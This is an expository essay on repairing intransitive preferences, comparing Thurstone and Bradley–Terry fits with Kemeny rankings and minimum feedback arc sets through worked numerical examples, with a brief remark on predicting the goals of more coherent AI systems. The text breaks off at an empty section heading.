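# Fitting utility functions to intransitive choices as a model of preference repair

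## What is an intransitive preference, and what would count as repairing it?

A preference ranks one option above another. An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. They are intransitive if this fails for at least one set of three options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a strong tradition, especially in economics, of treating transitivity as a precondition of rationality. Transitivity also matters in practice because much of decision theory uses utility functions, which assign higher numbers to preferred options, and no utility function can represent intransitive preferences.

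Statisticians and economists have several methods for turning intransitive choices into a ranking or a utility function. The output is always consistent because the methods allow nothing else. It is much less clear whether the output would match the agent's own preferences if those became consistent over time, for example through reflection or after a bad experience.

### Choices, cycles and numbers

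In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 choosing among three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B because it offers more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A because the gap in salary between them is large. Each preference makes sense alone, but together they form a cycle, a set of pairwise preferences that leads back to its start. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which would make A's number higher than itself.

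Intransitivity is slightly broader than cycling. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C also has intransitive preferences. If the agent must always pick one of two options, and no pair comes out exactly even, preferences are intransitive exactly when they contain a cycle.

An ordinal utility function records only the order of an agent's preferences, so assigning A, B and C the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describes the same preferences as assigning them 100, 2 and 1. In a cardinal utility function, the sizes of the differences also matter, as they do with temperature, where the step from 27 to 29 degrees is as large as the step from 41 to 43. Only a cardinal function can express that an agent prefers A to B by more than it prefers B to C.

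Real agents also vary. Offer someone the same pair twice and the answer may change, so researchers repeat the question and record a choice probability, the share of trials in which the agent picks one option over the other. Suppose an agent faces each pair from A, B and C a hundred times. It picks A over B in 90 trials, B over C in 70 and C over A in 60:

p(A over B) = 0.90, p(B over C) = 0.70, p(C over A) = 0.60.

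The last figure also means that p(A over C) = 0.40. If "prefers" means "picks more often than not", this agent has a cycle.

Two conditions extend transitivity to choice probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires that A beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates. For the agent above, p(A over C) must be at least 0.50 to meet the weak condition and at least 0.90 to meet the strong one. The actual figure, 0.40, fails both, and failing the weak condition produces the cycle. Violations of the strong condition are common. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, collect examples from perception experiments, gambles and the mating choices of frogs, none of which involves a cycle.

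A cycle in choice probabilities does not prove that the agent ever held cyclic preferences. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a thesis adviser who picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two times in three. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer meeting place, so each choice follows a transitive ordering that changes with the day.

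That explanation cannot save the agent with the 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. If it followed some transitive ordering on every trial, A would stand above B 90% of the time and B above C 70% of the time. Both would then hold at least 60% of the time, and whenever both hold, A stands above C. So the agent would have to pick A over C in at least 60 trials out of 100, and it does so in 40. (With only a hundred trials per pair some of the gap could be luck. Take the figures as exact.)

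The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences distinguishes preferences, which are states of mind, from choices, which are actions. According to the entry, for some agents, including machines, we can speak only of preferences that an observer reconstructs from choices. The argument below requires only preferences in this reconstructed sense.

### What the money pump leaves open

The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. The academic holds contract A. The dean offers to swap it for C for $20, then C for B for another $20, then B for A for another $20. She accepts each trade and ends up with A again, $60 poorer. If she foresees the whole sequence, she can avoid the loss by refusing a trade, but in Gustafsson's version she pays even with foresight. The dean first asks for a small payment to let her keep A and end the bargaining. If she refuses, he will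 offer B, and if she refuses that, he will offer C. She knows that she would swap A for C at the last step, so she would take B at the step before to avoid ending with C. Since she prefers A to B even after the payment, she pays at the start to keep the contract she already has.

Philosophers dispute the argument's assumptions, for instance that the agent would always pay some sum for each preferred swap. Even if all of them are granted, the argument shows that holding the three preferences together is costly but gives no reason to drop one rather than another. Any two of the three would be harmless, and Gustafsson is explicit that his target is the structure of the preferences.

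The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) makes the same point about incoherent attitudes in general, including cyclic preferences, and typically places the fault in the combination. On the wide-scope view, an agent can restore coherence by revising any of the attitudes involved. Some philosophers reject this for particular cases. If Ava believes she ought to do something but does not intend to do it, they think the rational response is to form the intention, and that dropping the belief would be a kind of cheating. This objection seems hard to extend to a cycle of three preferences, because each stands in the same relation to the other two.

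Economics has plainer examples of the same gap. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it and $3.12 when asked to choose between it and money. The two valuations are inconsistent, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show whether the higher one is too high or the lower one too low.

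A preference repair is any change that turns an inconsistent set of preferences into a consistent one. For the agent with the three choice probabilities, reversing any single preference makes the set consistent. The table also gives each preference's margin, which for A and B, for example, is p(A over B) minus p(B over A).

| Preference reversed | Choice probability | Margin | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|
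| A over B | 0.90 | 0.80 | B, C, A |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.40 | C, A, B |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.20 | A, B, C |

Making the agent indifferent among all three options also ends the cycle, as does adopting any of the three remaining orders, though each of those orders reverses two preferences. Changing just one preference to indifference is not enough, because an agent who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between C and A still has no utility function.

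*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an online essay on AI and decision theory, proposes changing as few pairwise preferences as possible. (The two names in the title refer to the standard axioms of expected utility.) The essay allows for several equally good answers, and a three-way cycle on its own has the three shown in the table.

The agent's least reliable preference is in the bottom row, where it picks C over A only 60 times in 100. Perhaps the agent should give up that preference, but this does not follow from the money pump alone. It requires a further principle, that an agent should give up whatever it chooses least reliably, which is appealing because a small margin seems to indicate a weak preference.

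### Three things that "weak" can mean

In the technical literature, "weak preference" means "at least as good as", which has nothing to do with strength. People also use the phrase for at least three other things: a choice probability near one half, a small difference in value, and a consideration that only breaks ties.

An old example, which He and Natenzon retell, distinguishes the first two. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child still cannot decide between either bicycle and the pony, but when made to choose between the two bicycles, immediately takes the one with the bell. The bell adds very little value, yet it settles the choice between the bicycles almost every time. The choice between bicycle and pony is close to an even split because the two are hard to compare. If the child had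 compared them precisely and found them equally good, adding the bell would have been enough to make the child choose the bicycle over the pony.

The difference in area between two rectangles can be measured, unlike the true difference in value between two bicycles. In a 1969 experiment reported by He and Natenzon, Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape and 67% of the time when it had a different shape, although the difference in area was the same. So a choice probability reflects how easy the options are to compare as well as how much they differ in value or size, and a large difference between very unlike options can produce a choice probability near one half.

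Tie-breakers are different again. Picture a tenant who ranks flats by safety and looks at the color of the front door only when two flats are equally safe. Between two equally safe flats she takes the blue door every time, a choice probability of 1. Yet no shade of blue would make up for the slightest loss of safety. Small differences in value do not behave like this, because they add up: with enough bells, baskets and spare tires the child might well take the bicycle over the pony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* calls the tenant's pattern lexicographic, and credits the economist Gérard Debreu with the proof that no standard utility function represents it. (The proof concerns goods that vary continuously. For a short list of flats suitable numbers do exist, but the order they give does not reveal that color was only ever a tie-breaker.)

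The probability p(C over A) = 0.60 could arise in several ways. C may be slightly better than A, and the agent a little careless. A and C may differ in ways that matter a great deal to the agent, so that it finds the comparison hard. Or the two may be level on everything important, and in 100 trials the agent picks at random in 80 and lets a tie-breaker in favor of C decide the other 20, giving an expected 40 + 20 = 60 choices of C. The 0.90 for A over B might be due only to a bell. A method that gives up the 0.60 preference to preserve the 0.90 one keeps the more reliable choice, but it may lose something the agent cares about a great deal to keep something trivial.

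### Three ways to read a fitted utility function

Suppose a method takes the three choice probabilities and returns numbers that rank A first, B second and C third. People use such a result to support at least three different claims, often without saying which one they are making.

The most modest interpretation treats the fit as a summary of the data, which compresses many choices into a few scores and is judged by how closely those scores reproduce the choices. For this agent, the scores must get the majority choice wrong for at least one pair of options. The summary can still be useful, just as the average number of children per family is useful even though no family has exactly that number.

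A bolder claim is that the fit estimates the agent's true preferences, which errors of attention or reasoning have hidden. Economists call this preference purification. Infante and colleagues accept it where some independent standard exists. If two energy suppliers sell exactly the same product and a customer picks the more expensive tariff, it is reasonable to call the choice a mistake. They see no such standard for the coffee mug. They think purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that its advocates don't explain how that inner agent thinks. One can avoid assuming an inner agent by defining true preferences as those of the nearest consistent version of the person. But here again, a cycle can have several consistent versions that are equally near.

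The third claim is a prediction that if the agent's preferences become consistent, they will match the fitted ones. Unlike the estimate, this can be tested fairly directly by recording the choices, fitting the numbers, waiting until the agent has changed, and recording the choices again. A fit that ranks A, B, C predicts that p(C over A) will fall below 0.50 while p(A over B) and p(B over C) stay above it. If p(A over B) falls below 0.50 instead, the prediction was wrong, even if the fit was a good summary of the original choices. The prediction can also fail when the estimate is right, because an agent may never correct its errors. It can succeed even if the agent had no true preferences at first and formed them only as it changed.

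Researchers can observe repair directly, at least in people. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked subjects which rules they wanted their choices to obey, including transitivity, and then had them choose between lotteries. Around 85% wanted a given rule to choose for them. When a subject's choices broke a rule the subject had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let the subject change the choices, renounce the rule or leave both as they were. Subjects changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of violations, renounced the rule in 13% and kept the inconsistency in just over a third. These rates pool six rules, so they do not show how often people repaired cycles or which preference they changed when they did. They do show that a prediction about repair has to account for agents that notice an inconsistency and keep it.

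For AI systems, the prediction matters most. These systems usually have no built-in utility function, and *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* argues that they may grow more coherent through deliberate design, competitive pressure or changes they make to themselves. If a utility function fitted to a system's present choices predicts where its preferences will settle, developers can learn in advance what a more coherent successor would pursue. Otherwise, a good fit could leave them confident about the wrong goals.

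## How do Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models turn choices into utilities?

Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models treat an agent's inconsistency as noise. Both are random utility models: each option has a fixed average utility, its utility on any one occasion varies around that average, and the agent picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. Fitting the model means estimating the averages from the choice probabilities. The two models assume slightly different noise distributions but handle cyclic choices almost identically.

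### Thurstone's model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that people who compare the same two specimens on different occasions give different verdicts. He concluded that the apparent excellence of each specimen fluctuates, and he modeled the fluctuations with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Each specimen then has an average, S, and a standard deviation, σ, which he called its discriminal dispersion. An observer judges A better than B whenever A's apparent excellence is higher at that moment. Since the difference between two such normal quantities is also normal,

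p(A over B) = Φ( (S(A) − S(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2rσ(A)σ(B)) ).

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations.

Thurstone regarded the scale as an artificial construct and defined its spacing to make the fluctuations normal, so normality is partly a matter of definition. Some spacing will always make the fluctuations normal for a single specimen. Experiments can test the further assumption that the same spacing works for every specimen in the series.

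In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, all options have the same standard deviation and fluctuate independently. With that standard deviation as the unit of measurement, the formula becomes

S(A) − S(B) = 1.4142 × x,

where x is the point on the normal curve that corresponds to the choice probability. An even split puts two options at the same place on the scale, and a choice probability of 0.76 puts them one unit apart.

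The agent from the previous section picks A over B with probability 0.90, B over C with 0.70 and C over A with 0.60. Case V therefore puts A 1.81 units above B, B 0.74 above C, and C 0.36 above A. Added together, these distances put A 2.91 units above itself, so no scale satisfies all three equations and any fit has to compromise. Thurstone expected his equations to conflict a little, since real proportions contain sampling error. He proposed weighting them, because a proportion of 0.99 fixes a distance less reliably than one of 0.55, and then solving for the best overall compromise (a least-squares fit). Although he intended this method for small discrepancies, it also produces a compromise for a cycle.

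### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a positive strength π, and the options win in proportion to their strengths:

p(A over B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)).

With the score s defined as the logarithm of the strength, this is the same as

log [ p(A over B) / p(B over A) ] = s(A) − s(B).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A. If A's score is 1 higher than the other option's, the probability of choosing A is 0.73, and if it is 2 higher, the probability is 0.88. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so statisticians fix the level by convention, often making the scores sum to zero.

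The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry model in German in the late 1920s as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952. Bradley (1982) explains in *Paired Comparisons* that his interest came from sensory testing, where no instrument can measure taste and people find it easier to compare two samples at a time than to rate many. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, AI developers now use it to rank language models and to train them on human judgments.

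The Bradley–Terry model is also a random utility model, with a different kind of noise. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, retell an explanation from the 1960s. Suppose a sensation results from many small stimuli. If its strength is their average, it will be close to normally distributed, and comparing two sensations gives Thurstone's model. If its strength is that of the largest stimulus, it will typically follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side. The difference between two independent Gumbel quantities with the same spread follows a logistic distribution, so comparing them gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

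The logistic curve resembles the normal curve but has somewhat heavier tails. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice, and Bradley compares choosing between them to choosing between logits and probits, which are nearly interchangeable in biological testing.

The Bradley–Terry model requires odds to multiply. If an agent picks A over B at 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, it must pick A over C at 6 to 1. The agent in the example has odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C. Under the model, it would pick A over C at 21 to 1, or about 95% of the time, but it does so 40% of the time.

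### Fitting the scores

The usual way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Suppose the agent faced each pair 100 times. For given scores, the probability of its particular sequence of choices is

L = p(A over B)^90 × p(B over A)^10 × p(B over C)^70 × p(C over B)^30 × p(C over A)^60 × p(A over C)^40.

The likelihood L is the product of p(i over j) raised to the power w(i, j), taken over all ordered pairs, where w(i, j) is the number of times the agent picked i over j. Thurstone's model uses the same product but replaces the logistic formula for p with Thurstone's own.

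It is easier to work with the logarithm of L, which turns the product into a sum. Imagine raising A's score slightly. Each trial in which A beat B becomes more probable, and its contribution to log L rises at the rate 1 − p(A over B). Each trial in which A lost to B becomes less probable, and its contribution falls at the rate p(A over B). With 90 wins and 10 losses, the trials between A and B contribute

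90 × (1 − p(A over B)) − 10 × p(A over B) = 90 − 100 × p(A over B),

which is A's observed wins over B minus its predicted wins. The trials between A and C likewise contribute 40 − 100 × p(A over C). At the maximum the two contributions must cancel, so

100 × p(A over B) + 100 × p(A over C) = 90 + 40 = 130.

The same holds for B and C. At the best-fitting scores, each option's predicted number of wins equals its observed number, but the predictions for individual pairs can be wrong.

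In Bradley's example of a taste test of four versions of a food product, the fitted model's predicted wins match the observed wins, apart from rounding. The four versions won 66, 205, 56 and 45 comparisons, and the model predicts 65.99, 205.03, 55.99 and 44.99.

Solving these equations takes a computer or some patience. Zermelo's method starts from any set of strengths and repeatedly replaces each one with

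new π(A) = (A's total wins) / (sum over rivals j of n(A, j) / (π(A) + π(j))),

where n(A, j) is the number of comparisons between A and j. If all strengths start at 1, the first round gives A a strength of 130/100 = 1.30, B 0.80 and C 0.90. Further rounds settle at about 1.51, 0.76 and 0.87 once the strengths are scaled so that their product is 1. The starting point does not affect the answer, because the likelihood has only one peak. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same equations into a faster method, which needed about 12 rounds where Zermelo's needed over 1,200 on simulated tournaments with a thousand players.

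### Why only win totals matter

The fitting condition uses only each option's total wins and the number of times each pair was compared. Two sets of choices that match on both therefore get the same scores, even if they differ in which option beat which. In statistical terms, the win totals are sufficient for the scores.

If the agent also faces every pair equally often, the scores rank the options in the same order as their win totals. With n trials per pair, an option's predicted wins equal n times the sum of its chances of beating each rival. Adding n/2 to each option's total, as if it had also faced itself, gives every option the same list of opponents. The total against that list rises with the option's score, so an option with more wins has a higher score. Ordering by total wins is called the Borda order, after the voting method in which an option earns a point for each rival that a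 voter ranks below it.

According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo proved this result. Bühlmann and Huber showed in 1963 that Bradley–Terry is the only model based on score differences that always has this property. Thurstone's model can rank items in a different order from their win totals, but its predictions are usually so similar to Bradley–Terry's that this happens only when the totals are close.

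An example in Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper shows how little individual comparisons matter to the fit. A taster compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times per pair. The diets won 1, 7 and 7 comparisons, and the fit gave them strengths of 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47 (scaled here to sum to 1). Five comparisons can't split evenly, so one of the two leading diets must have beaten the other at least three times, yet the fit gives them equal strengths.

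### What happens to the cycle

For the agent in the example, the win totals per round of three comparisons are

- A: 0.90 + 0.40 = 1.30
- B: 0.10 + 0.70 = 0.80
- C: 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90

The fitted scores are about 0.41 for A, −0.14 for C and −0.28 for B, so the order is A, C, B. The table compares the fitted choice probabilities with the observed ones. The last column is for a second, invented agent.

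| Preference | Observed | Fitted | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

The fit reverses two of the agent's three preferences, although reversing only the preference for C over A would have broken the cycle. It keeps the strongest preference, A over B, but weakens it from nine choices in ten to two in three. Thurstone's Case V, fitted by maximum likelihood, reverses the same two preferences. It gives probabilities of 0.67 for choosing A over B, 0.46 for B over C and 0.37 for C over A.

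All three fitted probabilities are 0.23 below the observed ones because the fit must preserve each option's total wins. If it lowers p(A over B), A loses predicted wins, which the fit can restore only by lowering p(C over A) by the same amount. C then loses predicted wins, which the fit can restore only by lowering p(B over C) by the same amount. So with three options and equal numbers of trials per pair, the fit shifts all three probabilities equally until the odds around the cycle multiply to 1. In this example, the shift reverses any preference in the cycle with a choice probability below about 0.73.

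The second agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, so it disagrees with the first agent about every pair. Yet its win totals are also 1.30, 0.80 and 0.90, so it gets the same scores. The fitted utilities alone can't distinguish the two agents, even though each would pay to make the trades that the other would pay to undo.

There is a sensible argument for ranking C above B if choices are noisy readings of fixed utilities. C beat A, the overall leader, in 60 of 100 trials, while B beat A in only 10. Under that assumption, an option's results against a strong rival are good evidence of its own utility, and here that evidence outweighs B's 70 to 30 win over C. But if the agent compares B with C on different grounds from those it uses to compare either with A, its choices about A are not evidence of which of B and C it prefers. Fitted to the trials between B and C alone, the model would rank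 B first and reproduce the 0.70 exactly. Adding the trials with A reverses that order, even though the agent's choices between B and C have not changed.

When choices form a perfectly symmetric cycle, the fitted scores lose every pairwise preference. If an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time each, the three options have equal win totals, so the model gives them equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, make the same point with three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively. Equal scores fairly describe their overall skill, but the model gives each player a 50% chance of winning every game, even though the winner is certain.

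At least the failure is easy to detect. Fang and colleagues explain it by counting. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 choice probabilities but only n − 1 free scores, so ten options have 45 probabilities and nine scores to describe them. The surplus allows a test. Bradley describes a statistic that compares the likelihood of the fitted model with that of a model free to match every pair separately. When the scores are adequate, its average value is roughly the number of surplus probabilities. For the taste test, with two surplus probabilities (one pair never met), it came to 2.02. For the agent in the example, with 100 trials per pair and one surplus probability, it comes to about 75. (Failing this test does not by itself imply a cycle, because data with a clear ordering can also break the rule that odds multiply.)

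Bradley writes that, in his fairly extensive experience with food and consumer testing, the model usually fits well. When it failed, he often found that one product had a characteristic the others lacked, which affected the comparisons involving that product. The fit seems much worse for competitive games. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, studied professional matches in the video game *StarCraft II*, where players choose among many units and strategies. In their best predictive model, over 70% of triples of players violated the ordering conditions that Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models impose. Many of these triples may not be cycles, because the conditions also rule out milder patterns.

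### When some pairs meet more often than others

Total wins are a poor guide to ranking options that have been compared different numbers of times. Zermelo set out to solve this problem in *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*. He observed that counting wins works very well for ranking players in a complete chess tournament but fails completely if the tournament breaks off early.

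Bradley's taste test of four versions of a product shows the benefit of his solution. The first version won 66 comparisons, the second-highest total, but it took part in 251, and 140 of those were against the strongest version. The model ranks it last, behind a version that won only 45 of 115.

When the model is right, testing some pairs more often than others does little harm, because the extra trials make the estimates more precise without biasing them. But if the choices form a cycle, the fitted utilities depend partly on how often each pair is tested. Suppose the agent keeps the same three choice probabilities but chooses between A and C 300 times instead of 100. The fit now gives more weight to C's wins over A, so A and C get exactly equal utilities, with B below them. With more than 300 trials, C ranks first.

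If rock meets scissors more often than either meets paper, the model ranks rock first, which Spearing and colleagues find worse than the coin-toss predictions. If rock and scissors meet 20 times and the other two pairs meet 10 times each, the fitted scores are 0.42 for rock, 0 for paper and −0.42 for scissors. The model then predicts that rock will beat paper in 60% of games, although rock lost all ten of its games against paper. A researcher who collects choices unevenly, perhaps by repeating the pairs that seem most interesting, can therefore produce a ranking from choices that have no consistent order.

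### Options that always win

The fitting condition also causes problems when an agent's choices are too consistent. Suppose an agent picks A over B and A over C in every trial. A's predicted wins must equal its observed wins, so the predicted probability of choosing A must be exactly 1 against both B and C. No finite difference in scores gives that probability, and the fitting procedure therefore raises A's score without limit.

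Scores can drift infinitely far apart even when no option has a perfect record. Hamilton and colleagues quote the general condition for finite scores, which the mathematician Lester Ford stated in 1957. However the options are divided into two groups, some option in the second group must have beaten some option in the first at least once. If any division fails this condition, the scores of its two groups diverge without limit. In a variation on his taste test, Bradley imagines that tasters always prefer two of the versions to the other two. The data can still be used to compare the versions within each group, but they put no limit on the distance between the groups.

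An agent that always follows the ranking A, B, C has no finite Bradley–Terry scores. But an agent that always picks A over B, B over C and C over A meets Ford's condition for finite scores, and its scores are all zero. The model estimates the difference in utility between two options from how often the agent picks the lower-utility one, so it can't set a scale unless the agent's choices are sometimes inconsistent.

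The standard remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty or a prior that favors moderate scores. Newman recommends a prior under which an option's chance of beating an average rival is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is the same as giving each option one invented win and one invented loss against a rival with a score of zero. Every option then has at least one win and one loss, so all scores are finite.

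The invented comparisons pull the scores together. With ten trials per pair, the scores in the running example shrink from 0.41, −0.14 and −0.28 to about 0.39, −0.13 and −0.26. With a hundred trials per pair, the change is negligible. If every pair has the same number of trials, their order stays the same, so regularization does not restore either of the preferences that the fit reversed.

Regularization has much more influence over the scores of options that always win than over those of options that sometimes lose. If an agent always picks the first of two options, the regularized fit predicts after 10 trials that the agent will pick it 94% of the time, and after 100 trials 99%. The gap between the two scores keeps growing with the number of trials, even though the agent's behavior stays the same. The size of the gap depends on the amount of data and the researcher's choice of prior, so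 it should not be interpreted as how much the agent cares.

### What separate variances add

Case V and the Bradley–Terry model both assume that every option is equally noisy, so a given difference in utility has the same effect on choice whichever options are involved. In the example of the pony and the two bicycles, the child chooses the pony and either bicycle equally often. Both models must therefore give all three options the same utility, so they wrongly predict an even split between the bicycles too.

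Thurstone's full formula can handle this because it allows fluctuations to be correlated. He noted that an observer in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both specimens at once. The two bicycles are an extreme case, because both gain equally on a day when cycling appeals to the child, and the difference between them hardly varies. Suppose each of the three gifts has a standard deviation of 1, the bell is worth 0.2, and the bicycles have a correlation of 0.995 with each other and none with the pony. The difference between the bicycles has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the child picks the one with the bell 98% of the time. The same bell raises the bicycle's chance of being chosen over the pony from 50% to only 56%.

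Giving each item its own standard deviation also changes the distance that a choice probability implies. In another 1927 paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagines three specimens, A, B and C, each with a larger standard deviation than the last. Observers judge B better than A 71% of the time, and C better than B 71% of the time. Because B and C fluctuate more than A and B do, it takes a larger difference to produce the same 71%, and the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. Case V would make the two distances equal.

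Letting variances differ between options adds unknowns to Thurstone's model. If every pair also has its own correlation, the unknowns always outnumber the observed proportions, and Thurstone called the problem insoluble. Solving for all the unknowns requires at least five options if every pair has the same correlation, and at least four if there is no correlation. Most later work has assumed equal variances.

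Thurstone's model cannot fit the cycle in the three-option running example, even though it has four unknowns, not counting correlations, for only three choice probabilities. In Thurstone's formula, the standard deviations and correlations appear only in the denominator, which is positive. They affect how far p(A over B) is from one half, but whether it is above or below depends only on which option has the higher average. The averages are numbers, so they cannot form a cycle.

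The extra terms allow violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which Case V and the Bradley–Terry model rule out. If the plain bicycle is very slightly better than the pony, the child picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 98% of the time but over the pony only 56% of the time. However, the standard deviation of the difference between A and C can never exceed the sum of those for A and B and for B and C, so A must beat C at least as often as the smaller of the rates at which A beats B and B beats C. A Thurstone model that matched the example agent's 0.90 and 0.70 would have to put p(A over C) at 0.70 or more, whatever its variances and correlations, but the observed figure is 0.40.

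## How do Kemeny rankings and minimum feedback arc sets break a cycle?

For the example agent, the Bradley–Terry scores gave the order A, C, B, which reverses two of its three preferences. A Kemeny ranking instead contradicts as few of the agent's choices as possible. Finding one is the same task as finding a minimum feedback arc set, the lightest set of preferences whose removal leaves no cycle. The ranking gives no distances between the options, so it supports an ordinal utility function but not a cardinal one.

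### Counting disagreements

John Kemeny proposed his rule in 1959 to find a consensus among experts who rank the same options. According to Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, he began by asking how to measure the distance between two rankings. He set out geometric conditions for such a measure, including the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two rankings is never more than the total distance when going through a third. The only measure that satisfies all his conditions counts the pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders. As *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule* illustrates, this puts the ranking A, B, C at a distance of one from B, A, C and two from B, C, A. The Kemeny ranking is the one with the smallest total distance to the experts' rankings.

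Because the distance is a sum over pairs, the calculation needs only the share of experts who prefer each option in each pair. It therefore also works for one agent's choice probabilities, with repeated trials in place of experts. The agent contradicts the order A, B, C when it picks B over A (probability 0.10), C over B (0.30) or C over A (0.60). These probabilities add up to 1.00 expected disagreements in a round of three comparisons, one per pair. The table gives this sum for each of the six orders.

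| Order | Contradicted choices | Expected disagreements | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.60 | 1.00 | C over A |
| C, A, B | 0.10 + 0.70 + 0.40 | 1.20 | B over C |
| A, C, B | 0.10 + 0.70 + 0.60 | 1.40 | B over C, C over A |
| B, C, A | 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.40 | 1.60 | A over B |
| B, A, C | 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.60 | 1.80 | A over B, C over A |
| C, B, A | 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.40 | 2.00 | A over B, B over C |

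The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C. The Bradley–Terry order comes third, and swapping its last two options would save 0.40.

Because the agent doesn't always make the same choice, every order contradicts at least the less common choice in each pair, which adds up to 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.80. Each preference that the order reverses then adds its margin. A, B, C adds only the 0.20 for C over A, while C, A, B adds the 0.40 for B over C. Minimizing disagreements is therefore the same as minimizing the total margin of the reversed preferences, and in a three-way cycle this means reversing the preference closest to an even split. The order can therefore change abruptly. If p(C over A) rose from 0.60 to just above 0.70, B over C would become the weakest preference, and C would move from last place to first.

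Part of Kemeny's reasoning doesn't carry over from panels to this agent, because no panel of experts with consistent rankings could produce the agent's three choice probabilities. A transitive ordering that changes from trial to trial couldn't produce them either. The sums still make sense, but the ranking A, B, C has no set of underlying rankings to be close to.

### Slater's rule and feedback arc sets

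In 1961 Patrick Slater proposed a simpler rule for people's paired comparisons, which ignores margins and reverses as few preferences as possible. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On Solving Intransitivities in Repeated Pairwise Choices*, call the orders that achieve this minimum "nearest adjoining orders", and there can be many. The example agent has three, one for each preference that it could reverse. Slater's rule treats reversing a preference that the agent follows 90% of the time as no worse than reversing one that it follows 60% of the time.

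Both rules are easier to analyze as problems about graphs. Each option is a point, and an arrow runs from the preferred option in each pair to the other. A cycle is a route along the arrows that returns to its start, and a feedback arc set is any set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. Alon's *Ranking tournaments* gives a short two-part argument that the best order always reverses exactly as many arrows as the minimum feedback arc set contains.

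- Take any order and write the options from left to right. The preferences that the order contradicts are the arrows that point left. Without them every arrow points right, so no route can return to its start. The contradicted preferences therefore form a feedback arc set.
- Now take any feedback arc set and remove it. Some option must have no arrow pointing into it, because otherwise one could trace arrows backward forever and would eventually go round a cycle. Put that option first, delete it, and repeat with the rest. The resulting order agrees with every arrow that survived, so it contradicts nothing outside the removed set.

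The lightest feedback arc set gives Slater's rule if every arrow has a weight of 1, and Kemeny's rule if each arrow's weight is its margin. For the example agent under Kemeny's rule, the lightest set is the single arrow from C to A. Removing that arrow only deletes the preference for C over A, but any order that keeps A above B and B above C must reverse it.

With more than three options, Kemeny's rule does not always give up the weakest preference in a cycle. Suppose another agent compares four options with these choice probabilities:

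p(B over C) = 0.95, p(B over D) = 0.95, p(A over B) = 0.75, p(C over A) = 0.65, p(D over A) = 0.65, p(C over D) = 0.55.

The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and also A to B, B to D and D to A. The weakest preferences in these two cycles are C over A and D over A, each with a margin of 0.30. Reversing both would reverse a total margin of 0.60. But A over B belongs to both cycles, so reversing it alone breaks both, and its margin is 0.50. The Kemeny ranking minimizes the total margin reversed, so it is B, C, D, A. It ranks B first and A last, although the agent picks A over B three times in four.

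### Reasons for preferring Kemeny's rule

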